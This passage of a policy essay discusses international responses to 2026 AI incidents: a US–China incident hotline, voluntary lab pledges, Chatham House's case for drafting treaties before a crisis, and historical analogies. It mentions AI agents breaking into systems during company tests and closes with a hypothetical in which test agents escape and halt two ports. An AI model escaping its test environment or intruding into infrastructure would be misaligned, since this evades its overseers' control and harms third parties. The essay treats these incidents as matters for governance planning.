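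Anthropic and OpenAI moved faster than nuclear operators, who took three years after Chernobyl to found WANO. But WANO was a common organisation through which operators sent teams to each other's plants. Each AI company has made a promise about its own laboratories, and either could withdraw its promise without asking the other.

### A hotline for AI incidents

The American–Chinese channel is the new measure most like an international institution. The idea of such talks is older than the incidents. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommended diplomatic back-channels, like the "red phones" of the Cold War, four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

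The agreement came together quickly. Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios, reported that on 16 September the American government was open to discussing shared risks at talks that weekend. The talks were part of wider trade negotiations, and a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called them the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade mechanism. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on Taiwan's United Daily News website 聯合新聞網, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired the talks and agreed there to set up a channel for major incidents. American officials announced the plan before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, so the presidents were confirming what their negotiators had already settled.

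The two governments then published nearly identical descriptions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would be in November. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

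The incidents probably helped the channel more than the dialogue, because they gave the channel an obvious use. The Straits Times quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the OpenAI break-ins in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced a similar risk of misreading each other in 1962.

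Washington's willingness to talk has other explanations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China made it easier for him to approve such discussions. Relations had also been improving for months. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. With Trump and Xi planning to meet four times in one year, some AI dialogue was likely even without the break-ins. A special channel for incidents was less likely, since officials had discussed AI in 2024 without creating one.

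Like the 1963 hotline, the channel is cheap and limits neither side's technology. But the hotline's founders specified the equipment and promised to deliver messages promptly to each leader. The published descriptions of the AI channel have no such details. In the same Straits Times article, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked who would be at each end and whether the agreement defines an "incident", which might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The negotiators of 1986 argued similarly over which radioactive releases were significant enough to report. A government also can't warn the other side about an AI company's accident until it learns of the accident, from the company or some other way.

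### The exchange due by November

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. The presidents met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

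The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

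This understanding probably owes little to the incidents, which happened during company tests and involved no weapons. It also has a precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but the main source for it is one minister's account.

Officials had planned a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still treated the exchange as upcoming. Abiri suggested that it turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

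It is unclear whether the round took place. A 1 December Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, reviews the year's three Trump–Xi meetings and the latest disputes but doesn't mention the round. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen would let both governments say they had met the November deadline, but the presidents are unlikely to have settled who answers the line or which incidents to report.

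By then the two governments were arguing about computer chips again. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China called this economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. Because the AI dialogue is attached to the trade talks, a trade dispute could delay it even if both sides still want it.

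### Too early or too small

It may be too early to judge this record. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met eleven months after India's test, and eleven months after the attack on Hugging Face is June 2027. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq. Even the Chernobyl conventions, for which negotiators had drafts ready, took five months, and five months after the attack is mid-December 2026.

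The hotline is the fairest comparison for the incident channel. Moscow accepted the idea on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed the memorandum eleven weeks later. The same interval from 25 September 2026 ends on 10 December, so the lack of published rules for the AI channel is not yet a sign of failure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Alternatively, the shocks may have been too small to move governments. Trump had known about the break-ins for months when he told the Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very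 unlikely for the foreseeable future.

A plausible explanation is that the laboratories were American, so Washington could deal with them at home. Wilkinson and colleagues had argued in March that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate itself. Chernobyl, by contrast, contaminated countries that had no authority over Soviet reactors, which gave them a reason to want a treaty. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is the Australian portal, a single government website and so a weak basis for worldwide demand for a treaty.

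The chip dispute suggests that alarm over Chinese spying moves Washington faster than the break-ins did. In November, after allegations of Chinese spying involving the American chip maker Nvidia (Beijing called them groundless), the administration reviewed its export controls and tightened them within weeks. After the break-ins, it mostly accepted promises from the companies. The comparison is a little unfair, since a government can restrict its own exports without anyone else's consent. But the administration could also have imposed binding safety rules on its own laboratories, and by early October it had chosen a voluntary accord instead.

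The second reading, that the shocks were too small, fits the evidence on multilateral institutions better, because the American government knew about the incidents and still rejected international regulation. It is unclear which reading fits the channel with China. If delay is the only problem, the two governments should have defined an incident, named their contacts and tested the line by the summer of 2027. If the shocks were too small, another break-in of the same size will probably produce more company promises and perhaps another office in Washington.

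## Preparing institutions before a crisis

Governments can draft an agreement years before they are willing to sign it. For AI, this is a middle course between adopting a full set of institutions now and improvising after a disaster. Experts would write the rules and train the staff in advance, expecting most governments to accept the rules only after a shock. The guidelines behind the 1986 accident conventions and the American paper of March 1974 on nuclear suppliers both became useful after a crisis, although their writers had not been waiting for one.

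Wilkinson and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in their March 2026 Chatham House paper. They call it "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong, but they think that is nearly impossible at present.

### Why governments are deadlocked

The United States and China lead in AI, and neither wants enforceable limits. The American government prefers to shield its companies from regulation. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' training methods or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

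Other countries have their own reasons to hold back. Britain and other middle powers hope AI will make their economies grow and fear that strict rules would drive investment away. Many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology, so they care more about access to it than about regulating it. International bodies can rarely enforce anything, and the UN tends to weaken its agreements in order to reach consensus.

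Governments also know much less about advanced AI than the companies do. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Companies carry out most tests of their own models and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Falling trust in scientific institutions makes it harder for governments to agree on what the evidence shows.

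This convincingly explains why a binding treaty is unlikely now, but most of these obstacles would remain after a crisis. China would still want to protect its model weights, and the companies would still hold the records. A crisis would have to make inaction so damaging that governments accepted things they now refuse.

### Four factors

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, four factors decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

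- Framing: whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a threat to many countries.
- Legitimate authority: whether someone can act quickly, and others accept their right to do so.
- Existing pathways: whether there are already laws, forums or emergency procedures that governments can use.
- Aligned incentives: whether enough governments and companies gain from keeping the reform once the alarm has faded.

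The paper's list of conditions changes between sections. The lessons from the case studies include harm that affects all the major powers equally, and the conclusion lists five conditions, including new technical tools. Equal harm is an awkward addition because nobody can arrange it in advance. A well-prepared government could still face a crisis that harms only its rivals.

### What Chatham House recommends

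The main proposal is to draft treaty texts in advance. Chatham House wants each draft to settle its scope and main duties, let governments add or remove parts to suit the crisis, and rely on existing means of enforcement where possible. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. No sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it is also evidence that a prepared text can succeed without a crisis.

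The deadlock could also hinder this proposal, since governments would have to agree on a treaty's main duties even to draft it. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments can agree on wording more easily when nobody has to sign or pay yet. The IAEA's guidelines from before Chernobyl support this claim.

Governments would also agree on red lines, meaning risks they consider unacceptable, and on what should happen when someone crosses one. For instance, using AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to report the threat to other countries.

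AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies in addition to testing models. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the institutes' network the best place to base rapid-response teams. National laws would say which events give officials emergency powers, such as demanding a company's data or temporarily restricting a system. Courts would supervise the use of these powers.

Other recommendations are for developers to set up emergency contacts with governments and build in ways to shut a system down. Diplomats should practise with simulated crises, keep private channels open to rival governments, and prepare to investigate incidents jointly with them so that the governments can agree on the cause.

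### The three cases

The financial crisis began in 2007, when the American market for risky mortgages collapsed. It led to bank failures and frozen credit in all the major economies. Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks with loans and guarantees. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic policy. Governments adopted Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses, and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation.

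Chatham House attributes this response to existing institutions, a shared understanding of how the crisis spread, and harm that hit the major economies at the same time. But poorer countries had little influence on the new rules, and cooperation was weak at first. Bruegel (2010), a Brussels think tank, found that governments had no agreement on how to share the losses from failing international banks and resorted to protecting the parts in their own countries.

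WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A cybersecurity researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very little international action, because no institution had the authority or a plan to organise it. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that attacks on hospitals are unacceptable, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, so the attack reinforced an existing rule.

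Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their example of failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, but governments chose their own measures and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure to disputes about the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and WHO's lack of power. They conclude that the pandemic produced "little or no durable international architecture".

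According to WHO, its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. But the agreement gives the organisation no authority over national policy, according to a clause quoted in India Today NE's *WHO adopts first global Pandemic Agreement*, and governments can't sign it yet because they haven't finished one of its annexes. The COVID-19 pandemic also shows that having an institution in place before a crisis isn't enough, since WHO had emergency procedures and used them, but its members did not follow its lead.

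### From the Forum to the Board

The Financial Stability Board is the strongest of these examples, and it was largely an older body, the Financial Stability Forum, with more members and duties. After financial crises in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997–98, the G7 countries asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, how regulators could cooperate better. He found that separate bodies watched banks, insurers and securities markets, but none watched the whole system. The Forum first met in April 1999 to fill this gap.

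Pagliari (2013), in *Governing Financial Stability*, describes the Forum's first decade as disappointing. The Forum chose twelve financial standards for countries to adopt, but reviews of their compliance were voluntary, and the United States refused to undergo one until 2008. Members discussed the strain in the American housing market before the crisis but did little about it.

In October 2007 the G7's finance officials nevertheless gave the Forum the lead in planning reforms, and in April 2008 it published 67 recommendations. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed five months later. The G20's leaders held their first summit that November, and their reform agenda closely followed the Forum's plan (Helleiner, 2010, *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*). The leaders turned the Forum into the Board the following April.

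| | Forum, just before the change | Board, from April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 countries and territories, plus international bodies | 24 countries and territories, the European Commission and international bodies |
| Tasks | Assess weaknesses, oversee action on them, exchange information | The same, plus six more, including planning for cross-border crises |
| Members' duties | None | Apply international standards and undergo reviews by other members |
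| Staff | Very small secretariat | Slightly larger secretariat with a full-time head |
| Legally enforceable rules | No | No |

The founding announcement of the Financial Stability Board (2009) explicitly kept the mandate of its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum. Mario Draghi, the Forum's chairman, stayed on in that role. In a statement the same day, he said that the Forum had been "re-launched" under a new name to mark a change. The reform was therefore more like the new powers that governments gave the IAEA after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program than like the founding of a new institution.

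The Forum is a weaker example of preparation than it first appears, because it was a response to earlier crises and had no reform plan ready when the trouble began in 2007. Its advantage was that the right officials already met regularly, and they had about seven months to write a plan before the worst of the crisis. Officials might have less time in an AI emergency.

Incentives mattered too. Helleiner explains that American officials faced heavy pressure at home to regulate banks more strictly but worried that foreign banks would gain an advantage, so they wanted other countries to tighten their rules at the same time. The United States could have the same motive with AI if it first imposed strict rules on its own laboratories, but so far it has preferred a voluntary accord.

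### How strong the evidence is

Wilkinson and colleagues relied on published research and interviews with crisis experts in 2025. They chose three crises that differed in scale and in how governments responded, one of them a clear failure. This improves on accounts of nuclear history that list only the shocks that led to institutions.

Even so, three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors. The financial crisis had nearly all the favourable conditions and COVID-19 had few, so it is impossible to tell which ones made the difference. The factors also came from the same cases they are meant to explain. And because all three cases are crises, they can't show whether patient diplomacy would have worked without one.

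None of the cases tests the main recommendation, because no complete treaty was ready before the financial crisis, WannaCry or COVID-19. Chernobyl comes closer. Governments already had drafts on notification and assistance but not on reactor safety, where agreeing a treaty took them far longer. The drafts probably explain part of that difference, although the notification and assistance treaties also committed governments to less.

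### Objections to preparing for a crisis

An agreement drafted in advance may not suit the crisis that occurs. Governments could spend years on a treaty about AI-designed weapons and then face a financial crash caused by trading programs. Chatham House proposes writing agreements in separate parts that governments can combine. It is safer to start with duties that suit almost any accident, such as warning other countries, preserving evidence and sending help. Negotiators adapted such duties after Chernobyl, but limits on a particular type of model would be harder to adapt.

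Public attention may also fade before governments agree. Governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement for more than three years, but left out the annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria and the vaccines developed from them. In May 2026 they extended talks on the annex by up to a year, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications, which could take until 2028 or 2029. "The longer it drags on, the harder it gets," said Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired a review of the pandemic response. In November 2026 WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gave May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex.

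A ready draft would have saved some of that time, but the main obstacle was that countries' interests conflicted. Several countries, especially in Africa, want guaranteed access to vaccines in return for sharing samples. European governments fear that a compulsory scheme would discourage research. Drafting early can't settle such disputes, but it can reveal them and let negotiators separate them from the parts everyone accepts.

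Rules that governments adopt in a hurry may be bad and hard to remove. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and see this as a reason to write rules calmly beforehand. Governments could also make emergency rules expire unless renewed. Frightened officials might still adopt an old draft without checking it, because it looks finished. This is a particular problem for AI, where technical limits go out of date quickly.

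Preparation also gives some governments more influence than others. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that countries should prepare for this reason, warning that those that don't will have rules imposed on them. The Forum had only 12 member countries and territories when it wrote the plan for financial reform, and the new members joined about a year later, after the G20 had largely adopted the plan. The Forum's design had also favoured powerful countries. According to research by Reisenbichler, summarised in AICGS's *Transatlantic Competition Over Institutional Design* (2015), the United States wanted finance ministries to lead the body, European countries preferred independent regulators, and the American design largely prevailed.

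Chatham House proposes helping poorer countries train officials and share technical facilities, and it sees the UN's AI dialogue as a place to discuss drafts. These measures would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, since most of the expertise is in the United States and China. But refusing to prepare would hardly be fairer, because in an emergency the strongest governments would probably write the rules among themselves.

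The hardest objection is that the first serious AI crisis might be too severe for anyone to learn from. Shutdown systems and response teams could reduce the damage during a crisis, so they are worth having even if no treaty follows. But a treaty adopted only after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent or contain it, so preparing for a crisis is a poor substitute for agreeing on the most important limits beforehand.

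### A hypothetical incident at two ports

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents that look for flaws in software. Some of them escape from the test and break into a program that schedules cranes at container ports. The port of Rotterdam and the Chinese port of Ningbo stop working for three days. The company discovers the escape on the first evening, while Chinese investigators see only an intrusion from American internet addresses.

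In an unprepared system, the company's lawyers spend two days deciding whom to tell. Dutch police ask for the company's records through ordinary legal channels, which takes weeks. The agents keep running on rented servers in other countries because nobody is sure who can order the servers' owners to act. Chinese officials publicly accuse the United States of an attack before the company admits its mistake, and American officials can't give a convincing answer because they have just heard about the escape.

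In a prepared system, the company must report any escape to the American safety institute within six hours. The institute orders the company to stop the agents and calls designated officials in the Netherlands and China, who have practised this with the institute. It sends them a description of the agents' methods so that the ports can block further break-ins. The server owners have already agreed to act on such a warning. By the second day, investigators from all three countries are examining the same records.

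| Decision | What governments could settle beforehand | What they would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to report | A definition of an incident and a deadline | Doubtful cases |
| Whom to call | Names, equipment and regular tests | How much to reveal about secret intelligence |
| Whether to stop the agents | Who can give the order in each country | Whether to shut down a system that hospitals also use |
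| What caused the shutdown | Which records to keep and who may see them | Whether to believe the other side |
| Who pays | A rule on liability | How much the damage was worth |
| Whether to adopt a treaty | The text | Whether to sign it |

The new American–Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry such calls once it has clear rules. A reporting deadline would help, because the disclosures of 2026 were slow.

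Preparation would help most in the first few days, when a mistaken accusation could do more harm than the closed ports. It would help less with the treaty, because the laboratory is American but the damage in this case falls on China and the Netherlands. The United States might accept a duty to warn other countries, since this would be a small commitment and would protect it from similar accidents abroad. It would probably still refuse foreign inspections of its laboratories, even if the treaty were well drafted.
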